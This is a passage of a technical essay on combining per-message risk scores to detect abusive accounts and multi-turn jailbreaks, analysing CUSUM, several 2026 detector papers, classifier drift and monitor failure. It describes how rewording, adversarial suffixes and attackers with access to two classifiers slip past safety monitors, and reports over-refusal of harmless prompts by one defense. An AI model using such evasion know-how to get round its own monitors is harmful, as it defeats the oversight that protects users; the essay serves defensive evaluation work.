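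The limits follow from the error rates the operator will accept. Whenever a series of messages brings the total to A, that series is at least exp(A) times as probable for an abusive account as for a harmless one. This holds for every series that ends in a flag, so it also holds for all of them together: the detection rate must be at least exp(A) times the false positive rate. The same argument gives the lower limit. Ignoring the small amount by which the total overshoots a limit:

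A = ln(detection rate ÷ false positive rate)

B = ln((1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate))

For the error rates in the running example, A is 9.7 and B is −2.0. The test would need an average of about 65 messages to decide on an abusive account and 16 to decide on a harmless one, compared with 100 for each. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer messages on average.

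Applying the old threshold of 6.91 after every message changes the error rates. By a standard approximation, about 91% of abusive accounts cross it at some point during their 100 messages, but so do roughly 700 harmless accounts. Most of those harmless accounts would have fallen back below the threshold by the end. Wald's argument still limits false alarms at this threshold to at most one harmless account in 999, however many messages each account sends.

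Permanently clearing an account is risky because an account, unlike a batch of factory goods, can change after inspection. It may change hands, or its owner may behave well only until the operator stops watching. If the operator keeps adding scores instead, the account's harmless history delays detection. After 100 harmless messages the total is about −12.5, and a new abusive owner could send 155 messages on average before the total reached 6.91.

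CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, amounts to repeating Wald's test, starting again from zero whenever the total would fall below zero. It would catch the new owner after about 50 messages. But every restart also gives a harmless account another chance of a false alarm, so Wald's guarantee no longer holds. At a threshold of 6.91, CUSUM would flag roughly 4,000 harmless accounts within 100 messages, and a harmless user who kept writing would eventually trigger an alarm. To keep the same false positive rate, an operator therefore needs a higher threshold for CUSUM than for the sum, and so finds fewer of the accounts that are abusive from the start.

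### A formula that counts the share of suspicious turns

Systems that guard chatbots often use simpler rules, partly because their scores are not probabilities. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) proposes such a rule for software that sits between an application and a language model and must decide within microseconds, without calling a model itself. The software compares each user message with lists of suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims of authority or attempts to change the model's role. Each category has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

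Corll first shows why an average will not do. Let M be the highest score in a conversation. Since no score is larger than M, replacing every score with M can only raise a weighted average:

(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ (w₁M + … + wₙM) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ) = M

If the threshold is 0.7 and no single message reaches it, the average cannot reach it either. Five of nine handwritten attacks had a suspicious phrase in every user message, yet averaged only 0.3 to 0.5. A lower threshold would catch them, but a conversation with twenty messages at 0.5 would still get the same average as one with a single message at 0.5. (The paper also claims that one suspicious message in an otherwise clean conversation would average 0.5. It would average less, because the clean messages pull it down.)

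The proposed alternative is:

score = peak + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest score of any message. The software adds 0.2 if scores keep rising over at least three messages and 0.7 if the user keeps sending nearly the same message. It caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7 or more. A conversation with four messages at 0.5, all in one category, gets 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and is blocked.

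However, the persistence term is an average, since it is the fraction of messages that are suspicious. One suspicious message alone gets 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, and so do twenty in a row. By default, the software ignores conversations with fewer than two user messages, so a single message never gets this score, but two suspicious messages still count as much as twenty. A suspicious message also raises the score more in a short conversation. One message at 0.5 and one clean message give 0.725, which is enough for a block, while a second clean message lowers the score to 0.65. The score rises with the share of suspicious messages, but the formula does not accumulate evidence the way CUSUM or Bayesian updating does, although the paper cites both as models.

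In tests on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. The harmless conversations, mostly real ones from WildChat, all had at least three user messages, so the false positive rate does not cover shorter ones. Nearly all the attacks were artificial. Corll took 5,529 suspicious sentences from a collection of single adversarial prompts, sorted them into four of the detector's own categories, and assembled them into 579 conversations, many of which were designed so that every message was suspicious.

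When Corll raised the weight of the persistence term from 0.375 to 0.400, the detection rate rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. Many of the artificial attacks consisted entirely of messages that scored 0.3, so adding 0.4 brought them all to the threshold of 0.7 at once. Real attacks would be less uniform. The final weight of 0.45 gave the best results on the same conversations, so those results are somewhat optimistic. Corll attributes 39 of the 54 missed attacks to low category weights, but this is doubtful because, by the paper's own calculation, these attacks would score 0.75 and be blocked. Some of their messages probably matched no phrase at all.

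About 82% of the flags in the test were correct, because one conversation in 18 was an attack. If only 0.1% of conversations were attacks, the same error rates would produce about 12,000 false flags and 908 correct ones per million conversations, so only 7% of flags would be correct. The detector also caught none of the attacks in two other datasets, where attacks build up gradually or use social engineering in ordinary language. Corll left these datasets out of the main results, considering their attacks beyond what a list of phrases can detect. No rule for combining scores could have helped, because the messages in these attacks all scored zero.

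Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes a rule that does grow with the number of findings. It is for software that looks for hidden instructions in job applications, and it combines findings within one document, but it would work for messages too. The score starts with the most serious finding. Each further finding, in order of seriousness, then adds half its weight times the distance still left to 1:

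new score = old score + ½ × weight × (1 − old score)

Barach wants to prevent weak signals alone from pushing a document to the top of the scale, because wrongly rejecting an applicant is itself harmful. The formula slows this rise but does not prevent it. If each finding has a weight of 0.3, the first three bring the score to 0.30, 0.41 and 0.49, and the seventh brings it to 0.74, past the 0.70 threshold at which the software labels a document malicious. Harmless passages never lower the score, so long documents are at a disadvantage.

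### CUSUM on the state of a chatbot

The system in *SafeDream* uses CUSUM to catch multi-turn jailbreaks before the chatbot gives a harmful answer. It reads the internal state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B after each user message, and a small network turns this into a risk score r between 0 and 1. The running total is:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln(rₜ ÷ (1 − rₜ)) − κ)

The baseline κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. If the total reaches a threshold, the system raises an alarm. If the total comes close, a second network simulates eight attacking and eight harmless continuations of the conversation, each three turns long. The system raises an early alarm if the attacking continuations would increase the total much more than the harmless ones.

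This baseline is too low. In a harmless conversation the log-odds equal κ on average, so the steps average zero when they should be negative. The total therefore tends to rise, because the floor cuts off downward swings but not upward ones. *SafeDream* assumes that it stays near zero. In the running example, a harmless account's total would average nearly 4 after 100 messages, compared with less than 1 for CUSUM on log-likelihood ratios, and more than a quarter of harmless accounts would have crossed 6.91 by then. The usual remedy is a baseline about halfway between the harmless and harmful averages. The problem is probably minor in the paper's tests, where conversations had about five turns and the researchers could adjust the threshold. It would be serious if an operator used the same formula for accounts with months of messages. The paper also cites a proof that CUSUM detects a change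 as quickly as possible, but that proof applies to log-likelihood ratios, not to this version.

The main test used 30,695 artificial jailbreak conversations. For each, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns, so that neither topic nor length would reveal which conversations were attacks. The table shows the results for the full system and for versions without CUSUM or without the simulated continuations. The last column shows how many turns the alarm came before the first harmful answer.

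| Version | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 0.891 | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 0.879 | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.825 | 0.53 |

CUSUM cut false positives by almost half, but it also missed more attacks and gave later warnings. A stricter threshold would have the same effects, and the researchers did not compare the versions at equal false positive rates. The F1 score rose from 0.879 to 0.891, which suggests a small gain. The simulated continuations contributed more, since removing them made every figure in the table worse.

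Even the full system has a high false positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, only about one flagged conversation in 90 would be an attack. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite any harmless test conversation in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn, so real users could well trigger more false alarms.

### When a model reads the history

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, let language models do most of the combining. One rates the current message from 1 to 5. Another reads the conversation so far and decides whether it shows harmful intent, and a third judges whether the chatbot's last answer could help someone do harm. The score of a turn is:

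F = R + (1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4) × √(αh² + βa²)

R is the rating of the current message. The value h is zero if the conversation was judged favourably at the previous turn and a fixed positive number if not, and a is set in the same way from the judgment of the answer. The history counts fully if the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all if the message has the highest rating. The chatbot answers normally if the score is at most 2.0, gives a restricted answer if it is above 2.0 but no higher than 3.5, and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one refusal, the chatbot refuses everything else in the conversation.

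In tests by Ma and colleagues with Llama-3-8B as the chatbot, the full defense reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, from 86.7% to 1.6%. The rate rose to 26% without the model that reads the conversation, and to 25% without the rating of the current message. The formula mattered much less. They tried replacing the square root with a weighted sum, a maximum or a geometric mean, and varied how strongly the history counts. Every version kept the success rate of another attack below 2% on two chatbots. They did not report how the alternatives affected harmless users, so a formula that stopped slightly more attacks may also have led to more refusals of harmless requests.

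The choice of threshold matters more. Ma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. At a threshold of 1.0 the system would refuse nearly all of them, and at 2.0 fewer than 20%. The lowest threshold is also the easiest one for catching attacks, because R is at least 1, so no score can fall below 1.0, and a system that refuses everything stops every attack. Fewer than 3% of attacks escaped at that threshold, which is therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that attacks are easy to recognise and false positives are the real difficulty. Wrongful refusals fall steeply because a single prompt has no history, so its score is a whole number from 1 to 5, and moving the threshold past 1 lets through every prompt with the lowest rating at once. With such coarse ratings, an operator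 has very few thresholds to choose from.

At the chosen settings, the system wrongly refused 12.4% of the prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and 18.8% with Llama-3-8B. Both rates were 2.8 percentage points higher than the chatbot's without the system. The test used single prompts, so it didn't measure the effect on long harmless conversations, where one mistaken refusal ends all further help. The formula also adds a penalty if the score has risen for three turns in a row. As written, the condition counts three equal scores as a rise, so a harmless conversation whose score stays the same would also receive the penalty.

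Tests on multi-turn conversations can mislead when the attacks are longer than the conversations they are compared with. Mishra and colleagues examined CoSafe, a dataset of 1,800 conversations for testing multi-turn safety. In the version they used, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. Any total that grows with each message, even a sum of meaningless scores, would look excellent on such data. They then built a benchmark where every conversation has eight user turns. On it, a fixed weighted average of their three warning signs (change of topic, sensitive information gathered so far, and a growing willingness to comply) reached an AUROC of only about 0.60.

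They then trained a small network on how these signals changed over the artificial conversations and tested it on 750 attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations, all with three user turns. It reached an AUROC of 0.919. Two safety classifiers that process the whole transcript, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, scored 0.997 and 0.695. Both had been almost perfect on the artificial conversations. A good whole-transcript classifier can therefore replace a combination rule within a short conversation, but it has to process the transcript again to update its result after each new message. This takes a lot of computation for an account with thousands of messages, whereas a running total needs only the last total and the latest score.

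## What does drift do to a cumulative score?

Adding up scores works because random errors partly cancel out over many messages, but errors caused by drift don't. If abusive users switch to wording that the classifier underrates, all their messages score too low, and the shortfall in the total grows with every message. A cumulative score can therefore fail while the classifier behind it looks almost as good as before.

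### Why bias outgrows noise

Suppose drift changes the log-likelihood ratio of every message by d on average, and the ratios also vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ. After n independent messages:

error from drift = n × d

typical random error = √n × σ

The random error grows more slowly because variances add up, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The error from drift is the larger of the two once:

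n > (σ ÷ d)²

In the running example σ is 0.5, so a bias of 0.10 overtakes the noise after 25 messages and a bias of 0.05 after 100. Neither bias would be visible in a handful of messages, since even 0.10 is a fifth of the standard deviation of a single ratio.

The same arithmetic applies to simple counts. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) points out that totals built from a classifier's verdicts can be biased even if the classifier is accurate and the number of items is large. The email filter described at the beginning flags 278 emails a day, of which 180 are spam, and misses another 20 spam emails. Using the number of flags to estimate the amount of spam would overstate it by 78 emails on an average day and by about 28,000 over a year. Random variation over the year would be only about 200 emails.

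Such a count is right only if misses and false positives happen to be equally numerous. In one part of the labelled sample from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI on Reddit, the detector missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25 others, so the errors nearly cancelled in the overall rate. They would not cancel in scores for individual accounts unless the same people had written both the missed posts and the wrongly flagged ones.

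Calibration errors can also add up. Wang, Vu and Singhal (2026), in *The Tag is the Signal*, sum calibrated scores for Telegram messages to estimate how many messages in a week or a channel have low credibility. Their best model had an expected calibration error of 0.084, and they applied it to 229,276 messages. If all the gaps between score and outcome were in the same direction, the sum for these messages would be off by about 19,000, whereas independent random variation would typically shift it by less than 240. The gaps may partly cancel, but the expected calibration error doesn't show whether they do, because it averages their sizes without regard to direction.

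Economists have the same problem when they use a classifier's output as data. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting confidence intervals have the correct width but the wrong centre. In its example, a highly accurate classifier labels job advertisements as offering remote work or not, and most of the uncorrected estimates of the pay difference fell outside the corrected intervals. An operator may therefore see a normal spread in accounts' totals even though all of them have shifted.

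### The million accounts under drift

In the running example, the totals after 100 messages average 12.5 for the 1,000 abusive accounts and −12.5 for the 999,000 harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in each group. The operator flags totals above 6.91.

Suppose abusive users reword their messages, which lowers the log-likelihood ratio of each by 0.10. Their average total falls by 100 × 0.10, from 12.5 to 2.5. The threshold is now above the average abusive account instead of below it:

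(6.91 − 2.5) ÷ 5 = 0.88 standard deviations

Only 19% of a normal distribution lies that far above its mean, so the operator finds 189 abusive accounts instead of 868.

Suppose instead that new slang spreads among harmless users and raises the ratio of each of their messages by 0.05. Their average total rises from −12.5 to −7.5, and the distance to the threshold shrinks from 3.88 to 2.88 standard deviations. The share of harmless accounts above the threshold increases from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 500, and the number of false flags rises from 52 to about 2,000.

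| Drift | Abusive accounts found (of 1,000) | Harmless accounts flagged (of 999,000) | Share of flags that are correct | AUROC for single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 868 | 52 | 94% | 0.64 |
| Abusive messages 0.10 lower | 189 | 52 | 78% | 0.58 |
| Harmless messages 0.05 higher | 868 | 1,980 | 30% | 0.61 |
| Both | 189 | 1,980 | 9% | 0.56 |

The AUROC depends on the difference between the average ratio for abusive accounts' messages and the average for harmless accounts' messages, divided by σ × √2. Rewording reduces this from 0.25 ÷ 0.71 to 0.15 ÷ 0.71, which lowers the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.58. An operator could easily miss this drop, because an AUROC measured on 200 messages of each kind has a margin of error of about 0.05. The same rewording cuts the detection rate for accounts by more than three quarters.

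A biased total can still be useful after the bias exceeds the noise, because the evidence also grows in proportion to the number of messages. A bias of −0.01 per message overtakes the noise after 2,500 messages, but by then the average abusive account has a total of over 300, and losing 25 hardly matters. The effect of the bias depends on its size relative to the average evidence per message, which is 0.125 here. If rewording lowers the score by 0.10 per message, the remaining 0.025 still makes the total rise, but the operator would need nearly 1,000 messages instead of 100 to find 87% of abusive accounts. If rewording lowered the score by more than 0.125 per message, the average abusive total would fall with every message, and waiting for more evidence would eventually make detection worse.

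### Errors that an account's messages share

So far, drift has affected all abusive accounts or all harmless accounts equally, and the remaining errors have been independent. In practice, one person's messages share a subject and a style, so the classifier tends to misjudge them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the ratios of any two messages from the same account, then:

variance of the total = n × σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

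The first part is the variance for independent messages. The factor in brackets adds the n × (n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρ × σ². *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification* uses the same algebra for averaging several classifiers' outputs. If the classifiers' errors are perfectly correlated, averaging the outputs does not reduce the error.

With a correlation of 0.05 and 100 messages, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The standard deviation of the total rises from 5 to 12.2, so the threshold is only 1.59 standard deviations above the average harmless account. Even without drift, the operator flags about 5.6% of harmless accounts, or about 56,000. It also flags 677 abusive ones, so only about 1% of the flags are correct.

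More messages make this worse:

| Messages per account | Harmless accounts flagged if messages are independent | Harmless accounts flagged if the correlation is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 50 | 99 | 23,000 |
| 100 | 52 | 56,000 |
| 200 | 3 | 86,000 |

A correlation of 0.05 can arise if every account has its own permanent bias, and these biases have a standard deviation of 0.11 per message. About 13% of harmless accounts then have a bias above 0.125. Their totals rise on average with every message and will eventually pass any threshold. An operator who knew about the correlation could divide every total by 5.95, and would then flag only about six harmless accounts. But the operator would also find only about ten abusive ones, because 100 messages with this correlation contain no more evidence than 17 independent messages.

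Many of the 56,000 would be people who often discuss a sensitive subject. Cacheda, Fernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Depression*, used Reddit data whose comparison group included people who posted in a depression forum but had reported no diagnosis. Some people post there to help others, and a classifier that reacts to the vocabulary of depression would misread many of their posts because of that same vocabulary.

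*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) describes a similar problem with sexual content. Many comments with high toxicity scores came from adult communities, where the conversation was often consensual. The researchers excluded these communities because they would otherwise probably have labelled harmless accounts as toxic. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) discuss how LGBTQ people use mock insults with one another to cope with hostility. An automated tool may classify these as real insults.

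The shared error can also come from the way someone writes. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares toxicity scores for posts in African American English and Standard American English. Most Standard American English posts scored close to zero, while the median for African American English posts was about 0.05. No sensible threshold for single messages would flag a score of 0.05, but a plain sum of 100 such scores would be 5.

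*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) isolated the effect of style on detectors of AI-written text by comparing 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers with professionally edited versions of the same texts. The same edits raised the scores of some detectors and lowered those of others, and heavier editing was associated with larger changes. The scores of an author who always uses the same editor could therefore be persistently biased, in a direction that depends on the detector.

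### Do one writer's errors cluster in practice?

These studies explain why errors should be correlated but do not measure the correlation across a user's messages. Such measurements are scarce, and the figures for the million accounts come from a model, not from observations of a real service.

The closest data come from university admissions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran two commercial AI-text detectors on applications to a master's program. Each application had about five essays. ChatGPT appeared one day before the 2022 deadline, so they treat every flag from 2020 to 2022 as a false positive. They report the share of essays flagged and the share of applicants with at least one flag.

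If errors cluster, some applicants receive several flags and others none. One way to check for clustering is to compare the number of repeat flags (flags on applicants who already have one) with the number that independent errors would produce. The table shows this comparison for the detector Pangram, treating a text as flagged if Pangram classed it as wholly or partly AI-written.

| Year | Essays flagged | Flags per 100 applicants | Applicants flagged per 100 | Repeat flags per 100 | Repeat flags expected from independent errors |
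|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | 7.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2021 | 1.6% | 8.0 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2022 | 2.8% | 14.0 | 11.9 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Repeat flags were roughly three times as common as they would be if flags were independent. A correlation of about 0.05 between flags on the same applicant's essays would produce figures close to these. The exact value is uncertain because the published percentages are rounded and there were only a few dozen repeat flags. Some of the 2022 repeat flags could also be correct, if a few applicants were already using AI.

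With five essays, the correlation makes little difference. If errors had been independent in 2022, 13.2% of applicants would have been flagged instead of 11.9%. With 100 messages, the same correlation makes the difference between 52 false flags and 56,000 in the running example. An operator who tests a cumulative score on short conversations may therefore conclude that the errors are independent enough, and then apply the score to accounts with many more messages, where the correlation matters.

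In the admissions data, too, a small change per essay became a large change per applicant. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of essays flagged rose by 1.4 percentage points, and the share of applicants flagged rose by 5.6. The cause is unknown. For their main analysis, Isley and colleagues used only settings that had flagged fewer than 1% of applicants on average in those years. An operator who acts on accounts should likewise measure false positives per account.

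### What exponential decay changes

With exponential decay, an account keeps only a fraction λ of its old total whenever a new message arrives. The contributions of a constant bias then form a geometric series:

d + λd + λ²d + … = d ÷ (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.98, a bias of 0.10 can shift the total by at most 5, however long the account exists. But the evidence is limited in the same way, so the average total for abusive accounts levels off at 0.125 ÷ 0.02, or 6.25, below the old threshold of 6.91. The operator therefore has to choose a new threshold.

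The table below covers accounts whose messages are independent and which are old enough for their totals to have levelled off. For each value of λ, the threshold is set so that a single check would flag 52 harmless accounts if there were no drift.

| λ | Largest shift from a bias of 0.10 | Abusive accounts found, no drift | Abusive accounts found after rewording | Harmless accounts flagged after new slang |
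|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 44 | 5 | 285 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 863 | 185 | 1,950 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 999 | 637 | 6,700 |

With λ = 0.98, the results are almost the same as for a plain sum over 100 messages, because the total always holds about as much evidence as 99 equally weighted messages. Faster decay limits the false flags from slang but discards so much evidence that the score flags few abusive accounts even without drift. With slower decay, the score flags nearly all of them and is less affected by rewording, but the bias from slang has more time to build up.

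Decay helps an account's score recover after the operator repairs the classifier. With λ = 0.98, half of the accumulated error disappears after about 34 messages, whereas a plain sum keeps every past error. But decay doesn't help people whose own subject or style causes the error, because each new message replaces the error that has decayed. With a correlation of 0.05, the score with λ = 0.98 would still flag about 55,000 harmless accounts.

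### Long-lived and very active accounts

The accumulated bias in a score depends on how many messages the account has sent, but a fixed threshold is the same for every account. In Cacheda and colleagues' data, the number of posts per user ranged from 10 to 2,000. A bias of 0.01 per post would add 0.1 to the total of the least active user and 20 to that of the most active. Users in the comparison group wrote an average of 641 posts, compared with 367 for users with depression. The same upward bias per post would therefore add more to the average total of the comparison group, which the system is not meant to flag.

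If a harmless user's subject raises each of their ratios by 0.15, their total rises by 0.025 per message on average and reaches 6.91 after about 276 messages. A user who sends 300 messages a month reaches that total within a month, while one who writes in exactly the same way but sends ten a month takes about two years.

An account's age can have the opposite effect. If new slang raised everyone's ratios by 0.15, a newly registered harmless user would again reach the threshold after about 276 messages. A user with 1,000 earlier messages would start from about −125 and need more than 5,000 more messages to reach it. The operator would therefore flag newcomers long before established users who use the same slang. Decay removes most of this difference because old credit fades. But if the operator checks the score after every message, active users still have more chances of a false alarm. Spreading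 the same activity over several accounts weakens any total because each account contains only part of the evidence.

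## How can drift be noticed before labels arrive?

In the running example, abusive users who reword their messages cut the number of abusive accounts the operator finds from 868 to 189. In the operator's records, the 811 it misses look the same as harmless accounts that it did not flag. Somebody would have to review accounts with low totals to find them, and few services have the staff for that. Operators therefore watch quantities that need no labels.

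According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), existing monitors track the inputs, the classifier's scores, or a label-free estimate of accuracy. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitor the relation between inputs and correct labels. It concludes that current methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they do harm.

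### Comparing recent scores with old ones

The most common monitor compares two sets of scores. The operator saves a reference window of scores from a time when the classifier worked well, and keeps a sliding window of the most recent ones, say the last 100. Each new score pushes out the oldest. After every message, the monitor calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = largest value, over all scores s, of |share of recent scores up to s − share of reference scores up to s|

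If 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.1, but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The statistic responds to any change in the scores, whether they rise, fall or spread out.

With 100 scores in each window and no drift, D is typically about 0.12, and a single comparison exceeds 0.19 about 5% of the time. The monitor makes a new comparison after every message, so its alarm threshold has to be higher than 0.19. One way to set the threshold is to run the monitor on many streams without drift, record the largest D in each, and pick a value that only a few of them exceed.

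In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong tested such monitors on four classifiers. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models about a hundred times that size. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one new kind: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, long texts containing a harmful passage, jailbreaks from public collections, or prompts with a suffix from an automated attack. Leong ran each combination of classifier and prompt kind 20 times at each of two window sizes, for 800 runs in total. The threshold was the 97th percentile of the largest D from each of 50 streams of harmless prompts.

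A run counted as a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream of harmless prompts raised no alarm. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. The other 106 had false alarms, though every changed stream raised at least one alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 messages. The delay was about 24 messages for DeBERTa on the public jailbreaks and 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish, so an operator cannot assume that a threshold or delay measured on one classifier will apply to another.

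The false alarm rates are less encouraging. Depending on the classifier, between 2% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-message streams triggered an alarm, and a large service may handle that many messages in a few seconds. The harmless prompts also came from a single source. When Leong mixed in code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. An operator can do the same, but would have to repeat it whenever the mix of users or products changes.

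### What sets off the alarm

Leong's monitors reacted quickly partly because the change was large. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by correctly giving the new prompts high scores. Leong acknowledges that the tests measured how well the monitors detected a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Such an alarm may mean that the classifier is failing, or that abuse has increased and the classifier is scoring it correctly.

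An attack is harder to detect from a classifier's scores when it fools that classifier more completely. Leong ran a smaller test in which the classifier actually failed, using 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, much like the harmless prompts before them, and the monitor tracking its scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, which the suffixes did not target, gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs.

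A second classifier can help, as disagreement among classifiers did in Chinavle and colleagues' study of spam blogs. Leong took 49 prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after an attack and compared its scores with those of another classifier. The scores differed by more than they did for 95% of clean prompts in 37 cases with Llama Guard and 46 with Text-Moderation. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of the messages flagged this way would be harmful, so disagreement is a reason to send a message to a reviewer, not to block it. It also gives less protection against attackers who have access to both classifiers. In a test with two versions of DeBERTa, such an attacker got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

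Default scores recorded when a classifier returns no answer can also mislead a monitor. Reasoning models, which write out hidden intermediate steps before they answer, can serve as safety classifiers, and operators limit the length of their output to save money. If the limit is too low, the model uses it all on the hidden steps and returns an empty answer, which the software may record as a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), three reasoning models returned no valid scores for 100 prompts. At 80 tokens, the model o3 scored nearly all of the simple harmless prompts but only about 13% of the harmful prompts with attack suffixes, which needed more tokens. If the default were "harmless", the unscored attacks would pass and the scores would look normal. An operator can catch this by counting empty answers separately.

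### An automatic repair that mostly failed

Leong also tested what a system could do between an alarm and the arrival of new labels. The method, conformal prediction, gives each message a set of possible labels instead of just one. The set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and the system passes the message to a person unless the set contains exactly one label. The system uses labelled examples to set the rule for building these sets, with a target of including the true label 90% of the time. After an alarm, it gives more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new messages.

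For three of the four classifiers, this reweighting did almost nothing. The system trained a small model to tell old examples from new messages, in order to find which old examples resembled the new ones. The model separated the two so well that every old example got the minimum weight, which had the same effect as no reweighting. With Llama Guard, the share of sets that included the true label fell from 89% to 17.5% when the paraphrases arrived, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. Reweighting helped more with DeBERTa, where the share fell from 91% to 39.5% and recovered to 78.5%.

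Reducing each text's numerical representation to 32 dimensions made old and new texts harder to separate. On the public jailbreaks, this raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the labelled examples were harmless and all the new messages were harmful, so the test mixed a change in wording with a change in prevalence. An operator should not rely on this method to keep a classifier's output trustworthy until labels arrive.

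### When abuse is rare

In Leong's main tests, every message after the change was of the new kind, but in a separate simulation only part of the traffic changed. There, a KS monitor with a window of 100 scores detected the change in 80% of streams only if at least 20% of messages were of the new kind. CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 messages to raise the alarm. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is uncertain, because it stayed near 6% in one of Leong's runs and rose to almost 100% in another.

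Even 4% is far more than most operators can expect. In the running example, abusive accounts send 0.1% of all messages. Rewording lowers the average log-likelihood ratio of these messages from 0.125 to 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest gap this can open between the old and new distributions of all scores is:

0.001 × [2Φ(0.10 ÷ (2 × 0.5)) − 1] = 0.001 × 0.08 = 0.00008

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. The part in square brackets is the largest gap between the old and new scores of abusive messages, and multiplying by the prevalence makes it 1,000 times smaller. Even if the operator compared all 100 million messages with another 100 million from before the change, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 0.00019 in 5% of comparisons.

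The new slang among harmless users, which raises each of their ratios by 0.05, is much easier to see:

| Drift | Abusive accounts found | Harmless accounts flagged | Largest gap in message scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 868 | 52 | 0 |
| Abusive messages 0.10 lower | 189 | 52 | 0.00008 |
| Harmless messages 0.05 higher | 868 | 1,980 | 0.04 |

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on two samples of 5,000 messages each would usually detect a gap of 0.04. A KS monitor can therefore protect harmless users from a drifting classifier, but it is almost useless for detecting that a small group has learned to evade the classifier.

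The operator would, however, see the number of flagged accounts fall from 920 to 241. The same fall would occur without any drift if most of the abusive users had left. If only 218 abusive accounts remained, the original classifier would find 189 of them and flag the same 52 harmless accounts. The operator therefore cannot tell from the number of flags whether abuse has declined or become harder to detect.

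### Confidence after a change of embeddings

Sometimes the operator causes the drift. Many classifiers work on embeddings rather than on the text itself. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model produces to represent a text. If the operator updates the language model but keeps the old classifier, the numbers no longer mean quite what they did when the classifier was trained.

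In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, and then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, the same as guessing. But average confidence, the probability the classifier assigned to its predicted label, fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.8. The noise moved many comments across the decision boundary, often to a point just as far from it on the other side.

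The paper concludes that monitoring average confidence will not reliably reveal the failure. That is true if the operator only checks that confidence stays above a fixed level. Comparing the average with that of a reference window should raise an alarm quickly, because an update affects every message and a fall of 0.12 in the average is large. However, the alarm would not show that the classifier was now guessing.

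The paper's most striking claim is that a tiny change is enough. It describes noise of 0.02 as a rotation of the embedding by about 1 degree. But 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the embeddings have 896 coordinates and a length of 1:

length of the noise = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

angle = arctan(0.6) ≈ 31 degrees

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost exactly at right angles to the embedding, so the arctangent gives the angle. A classifier that fails after a 31-degree change is much less fragile than one that fails after a 1-degree change.

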